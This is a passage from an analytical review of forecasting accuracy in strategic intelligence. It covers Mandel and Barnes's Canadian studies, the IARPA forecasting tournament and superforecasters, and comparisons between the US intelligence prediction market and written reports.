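*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a larger study, tested more directly whether easy questions had produced the good scores. It drew 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports. This time the analysts had used only words, and the researchers could translate 2,013 of the forecasts into numbers. These again showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. Key judgments, which the writers highlight as most important, were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts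 made with near certainty, at 5 percent or below or 95 percent or above, showed worse discrimination than the more hesitant ones. If the near-certain forecasts had been the easy ones, the analysts should have sorted them almost perfectly.

These tests make it unlikely that the analysts padded their record with trivial forecasts. But they only compare parts of the set with each other, so they don't show that the set as a whole was hard. Mandel and Barnes's outside benchmarks were all guessing strategies, which are a low standard.

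The most striking figure in the 2014 study, the 76 percent of outcome variance that the forecasts explained, also depends on how analysts phrased their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes counted a correct statement that something would not happen as an occurrence, so phrasing affected the base rate. Suppose an analyst covers many stable governments, nine in ten of which survive the year. If the analyst gives each a 90 percent chance of surviving, the outcome variance is 0.09, the discrimination index is 0, and the forecasts explain nothing. Now suppose the analyst rewrites half of the forecasts as a 10 percent chance that the government will fall. The outcome variance rises to 0.25 and the discrimination index to 0.16, so the forecasts seem to explain 64 percent of the variance, although the analyst knows nothing new. The ROC area also rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while the Brier score stays at 0.09.

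The Canadian reports used both kinds of phrasing. An outcome variance of 0.240 means that about 40 or 60 percent of the forecast statements came true, and this near-even split may be due more to the phrasing than to a turbulent region. The Brier score of 0.074 is therefore the safer figure to quote, but interpreting it requires a comparison with someone else's forecasts on the same questions. Even a simple rule such as "nothing changes this year" would have been a useful start. Without a comparison, we can say that the analysts were accurate on the questions they answered, but not that they were several times better than Tetlock's experts.

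### Missing forecasts and doubtful outcomes

The analysts mostly did not choose their topics. Mandel (2019) points out in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* that in traditional intelligence work, managers usually assign a topic or help shape it. But a manager who assigns a report on an election does not dictate what the analyst forecasts about it. An analyst who has no idea whether the losing side will riot can write about the turnout instead.

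A score for written forecasts also leaves out events that nobody wrote about. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, reports that in 1951 British intelligence reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and judged 25 correct and only 3 incorrect, even though it had completely missed the Berlin blockade and the North Korean attack on South Korea. Barnes's division covered the Middle East through the Arab uprisings of 2011. Failing to foresee them would have lowered its score only if an analyst had written a forecast that they contradicted.

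Mandel and Barnes left out about 20 percent of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened. To test the effect of leaving them out, they added them back, coding a partial occurrence as 0.75, an unknown outcome as 0.5 and a partial non-occurrence as 0.25. The Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090, so the restored forecasts averaged about 0.15, twice as bad as the others. This method is lenient. A 90 percent forecast with an unknown outcome scores 0.16, but it would score 0.81 if the event had not happened.

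Another 16 percent of the forecasts had no numbers because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might". Including these as 50 percent forecasts gave a score of 0.097. Adding all 372 of them would give about 0.11, so the published figure presumably covers only those with clear outcomes. Putting both groups back gives about 0.12, which is a good deal worse than the headline figure but still about half the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes are right that dropping these cases did not create the result.

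The vague forecasts do weaken another of Mandel and Barnes's conclusions. Few of the scored forecasts lay between 40 and 60 percent, which they take as a sign that analysts tried to be informative instead of playing safe. But an analyst who thinks the odds are even may well write that something "could" happen, and those forecasts had already been excluded from scoring. In the larger study, where analysts worked without numbers, 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts (44 percent) were too vague to translate into probabilities. When *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* treated all of these as 50 percent forecasts, the whole set still beat guesswork by a wide margin. With the vague forecasts counted this way, the overall Brier score would be about 0.15 if the other 2,013 were as accurate as the 2014 set.

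The recorded outcomes may also contain errors. Each expert coded a separate set of forecasts, and both coded the same 50 as a check. They disagreed on 10 percent of those 50, which is more than the analysts' 6 percent error rate. Random coding mistakes would mostly make accurate analysts look worse, because nearly every mistake would mark a correct forecast as wrong. Lenient coding is a bigger concern. The coders did not belong to the division, but if they saw the analysts' wording, they knew which answer the analysts expected and could have given loosely worded forecasts the benefit of the doubt. Suppose one in every 20 forecasts was wrong but leniently coded as correct, and the analysts had made each of those at 90 percent confidence. The true Brier score would then be about 0.11, which would still be good.

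Mandel and Barnes later published the data behind the 2014 study, including each forecast's probability, outcome and rated difficulty. The data do not include the text of the forecasts, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but cannot recheck the coding or judge for themselves how hard the questions were.

### One unit, or a profession?

The study covered only fifteen analysts in a single division, which is a small sample however many forecasts they made. Forecasts about the same conflict also tend to be right or wrong together, so the study's margins of error (7.0 to 8.2 points for the underconfidence) are too narrow. *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2014) adds a little more Canadian evidence. It scored 1,422 forecasts from intelligence memoranda and interdepartmental committee reports, and also found high accuracy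 and underconfidence. Many of these were probably the same forecasts as in the better-known study.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and reanalyzed the data. They found high accuracy and significant underconfidence whether or not the analysts had attached numbers to their forecasts. But these consistent results come from overlapping researchers studying one government's reports, so they don't show how accurate the CIA is. Tetlock and Mellers thought that neither Tetlock's earlier work nor the Canadian study had established whether analysts in general are well calibrated. They wanted researchers to sample far more organizations, questions and time frames. A later researcher tested about two thousand national security officials in several countries and found them badly overconfident.

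Accountability may explain the contrast. Mandel and Barnes think their analysts were cautious because they had to defend each judgment to managers and senior officials, while Tetlock's experts knew that nobody would see their individual answers. This fits the finding that analysts were more cautious on important questions. Training may have added to the caution. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that intelligence agencies warn analysts about overconfidence but almost never about underconfidence, and that these one-sided warnings may just push people into the opposite error.

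Some of the underconfidence may come from Barnes's table rather than the analysts' judgment, because the scale had no value between 9 and 10. An analyst who thought an event was 97 percent likely had to choose between 90 percent and certainty, and most people would choose 90. The American scale puts "almost certain" at 95 to 99 percent, while the Canadian one put it at 90. Accountability would still be needed to explain why the gap was larger on important questions.

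### What the unit's routine may explain

Barnes's division combined three unusual practices. Analysts attached numbers to their forecasts, managers reviewed each one and had the final say on which judgments counted as forecasts, and someone recorded the outcomes. These practices may explain the accuracy, but the study had no comparison group, and the evidence for each practice is uneven.

Using numbers probably did not make the analysts much more accurate, since Mandel and Irwin found similar results where analysts had used only words. But it made the forecasts easier to score. In Barnes's division, only 16 percent of forecasts were too vague to score because they lacked a number, compared with 44 percent in the larger set, though the reports may have differed in other ways.

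Review is a better candidate explanation, since it could account for both the good discrimination and the underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes describe each forecast as the product of an organization, because an analyst drafted it, a manager questioned it, and colleagues and other officials often commented. People who each know something different can correct one another's mistakes, but they may also settle on a probability too close to 50 percent. The average of many people's forecasts usually needs extremizing, or pushing away from 50 percent, for much the same reason. Scoring the analysts' first drafts would test this explanation, but nobody did so.

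Tracking is the least likely of the three to have helped during the study period. Mandel and Barnes suggest that a norm of caution may serve analysts well when they get no systematic feedback, and that regular scores could lead to bolder forecasts. Analysts who saw that their 90 percent forecasts almost always came true would presumably have started writing 100 percent now and then, or asked for a finer scale. Tracking did make the study possible. American reviewers still don't routinely track accuracy. According to Riehle, the group that grades a yearly sample of US intelligence reports marks them on every official tradecraft standard except accuracy.

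The scores also do not measure how much each error mattered. A Brier score penalizes predicting a war that does not come as much as missing one that does, and Tetlock and Mellers note that an analyst whose only mistake was to miss World War III should not expect praise. The scores also cannot show whether a forecast changed the outcome, an objection raised by Smith and by analysts quoted by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. This is probably a smaller problem for Canadian assessments of the Middle East than for American estimates of allied bomb programs, because Canada has less power to change events.

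Mandel and Irwin found that the forecasts lost a substantial amount of accuracy when readers relied on their own interpretation of the words used to express probability. They recommend including numeric probabilities in the reports. The division already had these numbers but removed them before sending the reports to readers.

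## The IARPA forecasting tournament, 2011 to 2015

Nobody could tell which habits made Barnes's Canadian unit accurate, because all its analysts shared them. IARPA's forecasting tournament had a better chance of showing which habits improve accuracy, because its winning team randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to different ways of working and gave every group the same questions.

The program's official name was Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. "Aggregative" meant combining many people's judgments into one forecast, and a "contingent estimate" is the agencies' term for a forecast that depends on some condition. According to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), the call for proposals, mathematical combinations of independent forecasts had consistently beaten both individual experts and groups of experts who deliberated together. Even a plain average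 was hard to improve on. IARPA wanted methods that would beat the plain average by 20 percent in the first year, 35 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describe the tournament as a response to a 2011 National Academy of Sciences report, but the call came out in June 2010.)

Five teams competed. Each recruited its own forecasters and built its own website, and IARPA sent all of them the same 100 to 150 questions each year. A team had to keep a combined probability on every open question. IARPA scored that probability for each day the question was open and averaged the results, so an early correct forecast scored better than a late one. Draper, an engineering laboratory in Massachusetts, led a team that gave the most weight to people who had been accurate in the relevant field. Philip Tetlock and Barbara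 Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, from the University of Pennsylvania.

### A question with a surprise ending

On September 1, 2011, IARPA asked whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by December 31. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) explain in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that "lethal" meant at least one civilian death. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, roughly how often such clashes had occurred in past four-month periods, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without a clash. In December the South Korean coast guard caught a Chinese fisherman fishing illegally, and he stabbed one of its officers to death with a piece of broken glass.

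The question resolved as "yes", although a civilian had killed a coast guard officer rather than the reverse. Even careful resolution criteria require someone to use judgment. The trained teams scored 0.72, which corresponds to an average forecast of about 15 percent, and untrained people working alone scored slightly better, at 0.66. The trained teams probably did worse because they relied on the base rate and adjusted for the approaching deadline, which is usually right.

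(IARPA used the original form of the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and runs from 0 to 2. The tournament scores here are all halved, to match the 0-to-1 scale of the Canadian and nuclear studies.)

### The size of the win

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent on 86.2 percent of all daily forecasts. These forecasts beat the simple average of the project's own control group, people who worked alone without training, by 60 percent, and beat the other teams by 40 percent. IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second year.

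The 86.2 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts every day a question was open, including the final days when the answer was often obvious. Each team also found its own volunteers, so the comparison with the rival teams doesn't separate better methods from better recruits. Tetlock and colleagues credit recruiting and keeping good forecasters with about 10 percent of the advantage over the other teams. They estimate that training improved accuracy by 10 percent, that teams and prediction markets improved it by 10 percent over working alone, and that better formulas for combining forecasts improved it by 35 percent over a plain average. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be added together. The evidence is strongest for training and teamwork, because the project tested both by random assignment.

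### Less than an hour of training

In the first year the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to one of two short courses or to no course. The probability course taught people to begin with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event had happened in it. It also taught them to average several estimates, use polls and statistical models where they existed, and watch for overconfidence. The scenario course taught people to imagine alternative futures, question their assumptions, and check that their probabilities added up to 100 percent. This course was much like the training intelligence agencies already gave. Later versions combined the two courses, and in the third year the researchers added a module on politics.

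Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared the scores of trained and untrained volunteers who worked alone.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (probability course) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% |

The improvement was small, but the course took less than an hour and still had an effect over the following nine months. The study included only people who had answered more than 30 questions that year. Trained volunteers tended to answer fewer questions, so the cutoff may have excluded the less committed among them and made the training look more effective than it was. But Mellers and colleagues analyzed nearly everyone from the first two years and also found that training helped.

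It is less clear which part of the course worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that used comparison classes had the best scores, while the political principles made no detectable difference. That fits the theory behind the course, but forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, and questions with an obvious one may be easier to forecast.

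Practice without training did little to improve accuracy. Everyone could see their own scores and a leaderboard, yet in the second year the untrained returning volunteers scored the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year they scored 9 percent worse, though that comparison is unfair because some of the "newcomers" had already forecast for rival teams. This suggests that intelligence analysts may not improve simply by seeing their scores.

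### Teams that never met

The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of up to 25 members, later 15. Team members could post articles, explain their forecasts and criticize each other's reasoning. In the first year, a third group worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. That group did better than people who worked alone without seeing it, and the teams did better still.

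Mellers and colleagues give average scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone barely beat someone who always answered 50 percent. Teams did better throughout, and training added little for people already on a team. Perhaps team members picked up the same lessons from each other.

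The result surprised researchers who thought that discussion makes people copy each other and repeat the same mistakes. The teams may have succeeded partly because they worked online, so nobody had to face a confident boss in person. Teams also received extra instruction in how to criticize constructively and hold each other to high standards of evidence, so the experiment tested teamwork and this instruction together. Team members who commented more were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2), but keen people probably comment more and forecast better.

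### Updating

Forecasters could update their forecasts at any time, and those who updated often were more accurate. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, call frequent updating the strongest behavioral predictor of accuracy.

Part of this follows from the scoring. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and two people both start at 40 percent. After 50 days the event becomes almost impossible. One person forgets about the question and scores 0.16 for the whole period. The other moves to 2 percent and scores about 0.08. The second person scored better through diligence, since their initial forecasts were the same. An intelligence agency would still prefer the second person, because its readers also need current forecasts.

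The researchers never assigned anyone to update more often, so they don't know how much it would help people who wouldn't choose to do so. Chang and colleagues found that the link between updating and accuracy was much weaker in the last two years than in the first two. Slowness to react was a bigger problem in the tournament than overreaction. Forecasts of 100 percent show why it is risky to leave an early forecast unchanged. People who made them in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent in the last fifth.

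### Superforecasters

After the first year, the project picked the five most accurate people from each of its 12 experimental groups, about the top 2 percent, and called them superforecasters. It put these 60 people into five elite teams. In the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin, although some experts the researchers consulted had expected them to fall back toward the average, as lucky winners do. Their average forecasts also beat the target that IARPA had set for the fourth year. In the first week of a question, they were about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in the last week.

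They also worked much harder, answering 95 questions each, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams, and making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6. Their more frequent updating probably explains part of the gap at the end, but it can't explain their whole lead, because they were already well ahead in the first week.

Selecting good forecasters clearly mattered. Those who did well one year tended to do well the next, which would not happen if geopolitical forecasting were all luck. The better forecasters also tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness. But tests are a poor substitute for a track record. In the study by Chang and colleagues, test scores, training and updating together explained only 10 to 20 percent of the differences in accuracy.

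The elite teams may have mattered too, but the project couldn't measure by how much, because it put all of the top 60 forecasters into these teams at once and left no comparable group in ordinary conditions. Some of the 60 had presumably been lucky in the first year and should have slipped a little. If their new teammates and the "superforecaster" label made them try harder, the two effects could have cancelled out, and the results would look as if luck had played no part in their first-year scores. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They wanted to test how the superforecasters would have done without the label, and whether ordinary forecasters would improve if someone told them they were "late bloomers".

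*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) concludes that superforecasters are partly found and partly made. That seems right. An organization that only wants better forecasts may just need to know that picking the best performers and putting them together works. Why it works matters more to anyone who gives extra weight to a superforecaster's opinion on a subject where that person has no record.

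### Why the average is too cautious

The project's biggest gain came after people had finished forecasting. Its formula gave more weight to people with good records or more effort, gave less weight to old forecasts, and then extremized the result. To combine forecasts, it turned each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), and calculated:

combined odds = (o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ)^a

The weights w add up to 1. The project estimated the exponent a from data, and it works as it does in the formula Mandel and Barnes applied to Canadian forecasts. When a = 1, the formula gives a weighted average of the forecasts on the odds scale. Values above 1 push the combined probability closer to 0 or 1.

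Suppose two analysts are studying a ceasefire that, based on past experience, has an even chance of collapsing. One reads an intercepted message and the other sees photographs of troop movements. Each piece of evidence is three times as likely if the ceasefire will collapse as if it will hold. Each analyst therefore raises the odds of collapse from even to 3 to 1, and forecasts a 75 percent chance. The average of their forecasts is also 75 percent.

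But someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by three twice, reaching 9 to 1, or 90 percent, assuming the two pieces are independent. The analysts' average is underconfident, even though neither analyst is, because it uses only one analyst's worth of evidence. The formula with a = 2 gives the right answer, since 3² = 9. If both analysts had read the same message, 75 percent would be correct and the right exponent would be 1. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, makes the same point about people who all hold the same information. Real forecasters share some of what they know but not all of it, so the best exponent usually has to be estimated from past results. A team that has shared all its articles should need less extremizing than a crowd of strangers.

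The method can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose instead that only one ceasefire in ten collapses. Each analyst now starts at odds of 1 to 9 and moves to 3 to 9, which is 25 percent. With both pieces of evidence, the odds are 9 to 9, or 50 percent. But extremizing the average with a = 2 lowers it from 25 percent to 10 percent, because the formula pushes forecasts away from 50 percent when here it should push them away from the base rate of 10 percent. The method still beat the others the project tried in all four years of the tournament, but it can fail on a set of rare events, where the evidence may have moved everyone upward from a very low starting point.

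Other teams also found ways to improve the average forecast. One corrected each person's overconfidence or underconfidence before combining the forecasts. Another found a way to distinguish people who improve a group's forecast from those who only copy the crowd.

### Small overconfidence

The individual forecasters were slightly overconfident. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. They found overconfidence of about 3 percent, far less than among Tetlock's earlier experts. Training halved it, and training and teamwork together cut it to 1 percent. As information came in, people's accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate. The remaining overconfidence was largest in the most confident forecasts.

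Tetlock's earlier experts had no training in probability, no prompt feedback and little reason to care about their scores. The volunteers got prompt feedback, had reason to care about their scores and knew that the project would rank them. Some were also trained in probability. But they differed from the earlier experts in other ways, such as forecasting over much shorter periods, so feedback and rankings can't fully explain their better accuracy.

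The tournament also helps to explain why studies of analysts disagree about overconfidence. Individual volunteers were slightly overconfident, while the average of many volunteers' forecasts was underconfident. A researcher could therefore find overconfidence by scoring individuals and underconfidence by scoring the same people's combined forecast. That fits the underconfidence of the Canadian reports, which were closer to a group's forecast than to one person's. This can't be the whole explanation, because the American nuclear estimates of 1957 and 1958 were also group products and were badly overconfident.

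### What words throw away

Friedman and colleagues used the tournament to test the agencies' objection that numbers give false precision. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions and rounded each probability to the middle of a wider range. With the ranges for the official phrases, any forecast from 55 to 80 percent ("likely") became 67.5 percent. They also tried three equal ranges, to represent low, moderate and high confidence, and two, to represent phrases such as "we assess", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Then they measured how much the rounding worsened the Brier scores.

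| Forecasters | Original score | Seven official phrases | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Alone, untrained | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Groups, trained | 0.136 | 0.8% worse | 17.8% worse | 48.6% worse |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |

Rounding forecasts to any of the scales made every group less accurate, so the finer numbers did carry information. But for most forecasters, rounding to the official seven phrases made almost no difference, since a loss of 0.7 percent on a score of 0.153 is about 0.001. The large percentage losses for superforecasters are partly due to dividing by very small scores. If someone gives 1 percent to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0001. Rounding that forecast to 7 percent makes the score 49 times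 as large but adds less than 0.005. Friedman and colleagues also report medians, which such cases distort less. The median loss for superforecasters was 1.7 percent with the official phrases and 54.7 percent with three confidence levels.

The coarser scales matter because agencies use them. The 2017 American assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election included a scale of probability phrases, but its key judgments used none of them. They were instead labeled "high confidence" or "moderate confidence", which many readers will mistake for probabilities.

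Friedman and colleagues estimated how many probability categories each person could usefully distinguish. The average superforecaster managed about 11. Their statistical model implies about four for an ordinary forecaster, although the test detects fine distinctions more easily in people who made more forecasts. The number of categories was related to training, teamwork and general accuracy, but had little to do with education, numeracy or thinking style once the model accounted for accuracy. This suggests that an agency could ask its analysts for numerical probabilities without first hiring people with more mathematical skill.

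The test probably understates how much accuracy is lost by using words instead of numbers, because it treats every reader as taking "likely" to mean exactly 67.5 percent and so leaves out errors from misreading. But the volunteers wrote numbers from the start, and the project did not randomly assign some of them to use words, so the test can't show whether the habit of giving numbers also makes people think more carefully.

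### How far the results reach

The questions had short deadlines. In the first two years they stayed open for 102 days on average, and never more than 418. Friedman and colleagues found that precise numbers improved accuracy at every distance from the deadline they could test, which is good evidence against the charge that the forecasters only did well in the final days. But the average forecast in their study was made only 76 days before its deadline, so the finding is weak evidence about ten-year forecasts like the nuclear estimates of the 1950s.

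Long deadlines would also make the project's methods harder to use. The project could pick its superforecasters after one year because the questions had resolved by then. With ten-year questions, it would have needed a decade to identify good forecasters and estimate the right amount of extremizing. Training and teamwork don't depend on waiting for results, but nobody in the tournament tested whether they help with distant events.

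IARPA's questions also had to have a clear answer. A minister may want to know whether a government is losing control, but a tournament question had to be more specific, such as whether the president would leave office by a certain date. The tournament's defenders rightly point out that clear answers make scoring possible, and that a vague worry can often be split into several answerable questions. But somebody still has to choose those questions, and the volunteers were given theirs. The tournament therefore did not test whether forecasters could notice dangers that nobody had asked about, which is part of an analyst's job.

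Volunteers could also skip questions. To stop people from gaining by choosing easy ones, the researchers compared each score with the average on the same question. That adjusts for difficulty, but not for people choosing subjects they know well. In the third year, the training itself advised people to pick questions where they had an advantage. The measured benefit of training was the smallest of the four years that year, so the advice can't have inflated it much.

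The most important doubt for intelligence agencies is whether results from volunteers apply to analysts. IARPA required each team to recruit people who resembled analysts and had planned to test the methods on working analysts in the final year. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were well educated (64 percent had some postgraduate training), mostly American and 83 percent male. They were also willing to spend months forecasting for fun and a payment of $150 to $250 that didn't depend on accuracy. Good analysts may be just as curious, but they also answer to managers, work to deadlines and have careers to protect.

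Friedman and colleagues think that professionals could do even better, since they work on these questions full-time, train for much longer and cooperate more closely than strangers on a website. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning, Tetlock's experts should have easily beaten well-informed amateurs, and they barely did. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the project's methods let amateurs forecast 30 percent more accurately than analysts with classified information. That figure comes from a comparison with the intelligence agencies' own prediction market, and researchers dispute what it means.

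## The classified prediction market, compared with reports and with outside forecasters

The amateurs' reported 30 percent lead over American analysts was measured against the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), a play-money market that ran on the US government's classified network from 2010 to 2020. Researchers also compared the market with the written reports that analysts normally produce. The market was more accurate than the reports but less accurate than the amateurs' best algorithm. People have drawn broader conclusions from both results than the comparisons support.

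### How the market worked

Only government analysts with access to the classified network could trade. Thousands took part, and several hundred traded regularly. They used points instead of money to buy shares that paid out if an event happened, so the price served as a probability. Traders chose their own questions, could change their positions at any time and could read each other's reasoning. Administrators recorded each question's price once a day. They settled most questions from BBC News, Reuters or The Economist, or from at least two independent reports, and could cancel a question if the answer was unclear.

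On an obscure question there may be nobody to trade with. The ICPM dealt with this by using an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and moves the price after each purchase. Its formula was the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. A trader who moves the price from p to r ends up with this many points, where a negative number is a loss:

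b × ln(r / p) if the event happens

b × ln((1 − r) / (1 − p)) if it does not

The constant b sets the size of the stakes. Suppose b is 100, the price is 50 percent, and a trader thinks the event is 75 percent likely. Moving the price to 75 wins about 41 points if the event happens and loses about 69 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of 13. The expected gain is 8 if the trader stops at 60, and 4 if the trader goes to 90. So traders have the highest expected gain when they move the price to the probability they believe, just as forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting their true probability.

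That holds for traders who care only about their average winnings. A trader who has few points left, or is reluctant to risk losing 69 of them, may stop at 60. If few others trade to move the price further, it stays too close to where it started.

### Reading a probability out of a report

Intelligence reports rarely contain a numerical probability to compare with the market's price. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues had developed a way to infer one in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012). They listed the forecasts in a document, keeping the original wording and leaving out any that depended on another event. Several readers then estimated the probability the document implied for each forecast, setting aside their own opinions, and the researchers averaged the estimates. Other people, who had not seen the document, judged whether each event had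 happened.

In the declassified 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, one of the researchers' test documents, analysts wrote that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence. Two readers put the implied chance that outsiders would not be a major driver at 80 and 85 percent, and a third declined to give a number. The one rater who reached a verdict judged that outsiders had been a major driver, so the forecast missed by 0.83. The readers gave Turkey a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of eliminating a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Two raters disagreed about whether it had happened, so the researchers could not score it.

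The 14 test documents were two National Intelligence Estimates, nine forecasts by the private intelligence company Stratfor and three documents from the defence publisher Jane's. They contained 237 forecasts, of which 187 had outcomes clear enough to score. Calibration was good, with an index of 0.018, close to the 0.016 that Mandel and Barnes found for the Canadian analysts. But the average gap between the probability and the outcome, called the mean absolute error, was 0.356, compared with 0.5 for always forecasting 50 percent.

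Lehner and colleagues argue that little can be concluded from the large error, because analysts leave obvious forecasts out of short reports. If a forecaster makes 100 forecasts and publishes only ten, all at 75 percent, the expected error on those ten is 0.375 even with perfect calibration. Analysts also prefer to write about things they expect to happen, which leaves few low probabilities and makes discrimination look poor. This is a fair defence of the documents as a group, but it is weaker for the Iraq estimate, where readers inferred an average probability of 62 percent for the 12 events that happened and 58 percent for the 14 that did not. In the other National Intelligence Estimate, on terrorism, the averages were 79 and 54 percent.

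The method's weakest step is deciding what happened. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed only 79 percent of the time, which implies that each was right about 88 percent of the time. Adjusting for these mistakes barely changed the calibration. Lehner and colleagues also noted that the error scores would become meaningful if different sources answered the same questions, as they did in Lehner's next study.

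### Reports against the market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, drew 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. The reports covered more than 30 regions, and each gave the agreed view of analysts from several agencies, who were among the government's leading experts on the subject.

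Because the reports were sensitive, Stastny and Lehner illustrate the process with an invented passage. In it, a country "will be more at risk of widespread internal violence in the next year" and one group might confront another's militia. The matching question asks whether the two groups will have a lethal confrontation before January 1, 2014, with at least 100 deaths in a week and at least ten on each side. Stastny and Lehner wrote 71 questions this precisely and kept the other 28 closer to the reports' vague language.

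Administrators posted the questions on the ICPM. Meanwhile, five experienced analysts who had not worked on the reports each gave their own forecast, read the report and gave the probability it implied, adjusted that figure for later news, and gave their own forecast again. Few people had access to the reports, so most questions had only two or three readers. Stastny and Lehner compared each answer with the market price on the day the reader gave it.

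| Source of the probability | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.302 |
| Report, as readers understood it | 0.416 |
| Report, adjusted by readers for later news | 0.394 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.371 |

Absolute error is a slightly odd measure, because someone who believes an event is 30 percent likely gets the best expected score by answering zero. But Stastny and Lehner got the same result with Brier scores. The market was also more accurate on both the precise and the vague questions.

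Questions reached the market between 13 and 237 days after the report came out, so traders could use what they had learned since. But the market's lead shrank as the delay grew, whereas newer information alone should have made it grow. Readers who adjusted the reports for later news also closed only about a fifth of the gap. Stastny and Lehner conclude that newer information accounts for at most part of the lead. That seems right, although several hundred traders could together have known more news than one reader did.

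The reports and the market were both badly calibrated. The calibration index was 0.097 for the reports and 0.047 for the market, which correspond to typical gaps of about 31 and 22 percentage points between the stated probability and how often the events happened. For the Canadian reports the gap was about 13 points. Of the events that the reports put at around 30 percent, 1 of 29 happened, compared with 2 of 22 at around 50 percent and 8 of 24 at around 70 percent. The market's probabilities were also too high in its 30 percent group, where 4 of 35 events happened, and in its 70 percent group, where 4 of 15 did.

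This pattern is overprediction, or expecting too many events. It makes forecasters overconfident when they say 70 percent about things that happen a third of the time, and underconfident when they say 30 percent about things that almost never happen. Only 11 of the 75 events in the reports' three middle groups happened. Someone who had known this base rate and answered 15 percent every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.13 on these events. The reports scored about 0.23, assuming each forecast lay at the middle of its group.

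Some of the overprediction probably comes from the way Stastny and Lehner wrote the questions. An analyst can be right that a country is more at risk of violence without forecasting a week with 100 deaths. Many questions presumably set thresholds like this that most events would not reach, and readers had to guess what a general warning implied about them. Traders saw the thresholds but overpredicted too, so the reports' wording can't be the only cause. Stastny and Lehner think the questions were unusually hard but offer no firm explanation.

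### Were the readers scoring the reports or themselves?

Readers of the same report often disagreed about what it implied. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their answers differed by 50 percentage points or more. A report that one person reads as 20 percent and another as 70 hardly contains a forecast. This may be the study's most useful result for people who write such reports.

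Disagreement among readers does not by itself explain the reports' larger error. Suppose a report is meant to convey a 30 percent chance of an event that doesn't happen. If one reader takes it as 5 percent and another as 55, their absolute errors average 0.30, the same as if both had read it as 30. Disagreement does worsen the Brier score, because squaring gives larger errors more weight. But misreading worsens the average absolute error only if readers' estimates are, on average, farther from the outcome than the intended probability.

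Mandel, who had researched Canadian reports, reviewed the study and thought that readers had leaned towards their own opinions when they inferred probabilities from the reports. They had just written down a personal forecast on the same scale, and people find it hard to put a recent judgment out of mind. Judges, for example, struggle to ignore evidence they have ruled inadmissible. Mandel found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' personal forecasts and the probabilities they took from the reports. Across the five readers, average accuracy on the two tasks correlated at 0.98. The readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read them.

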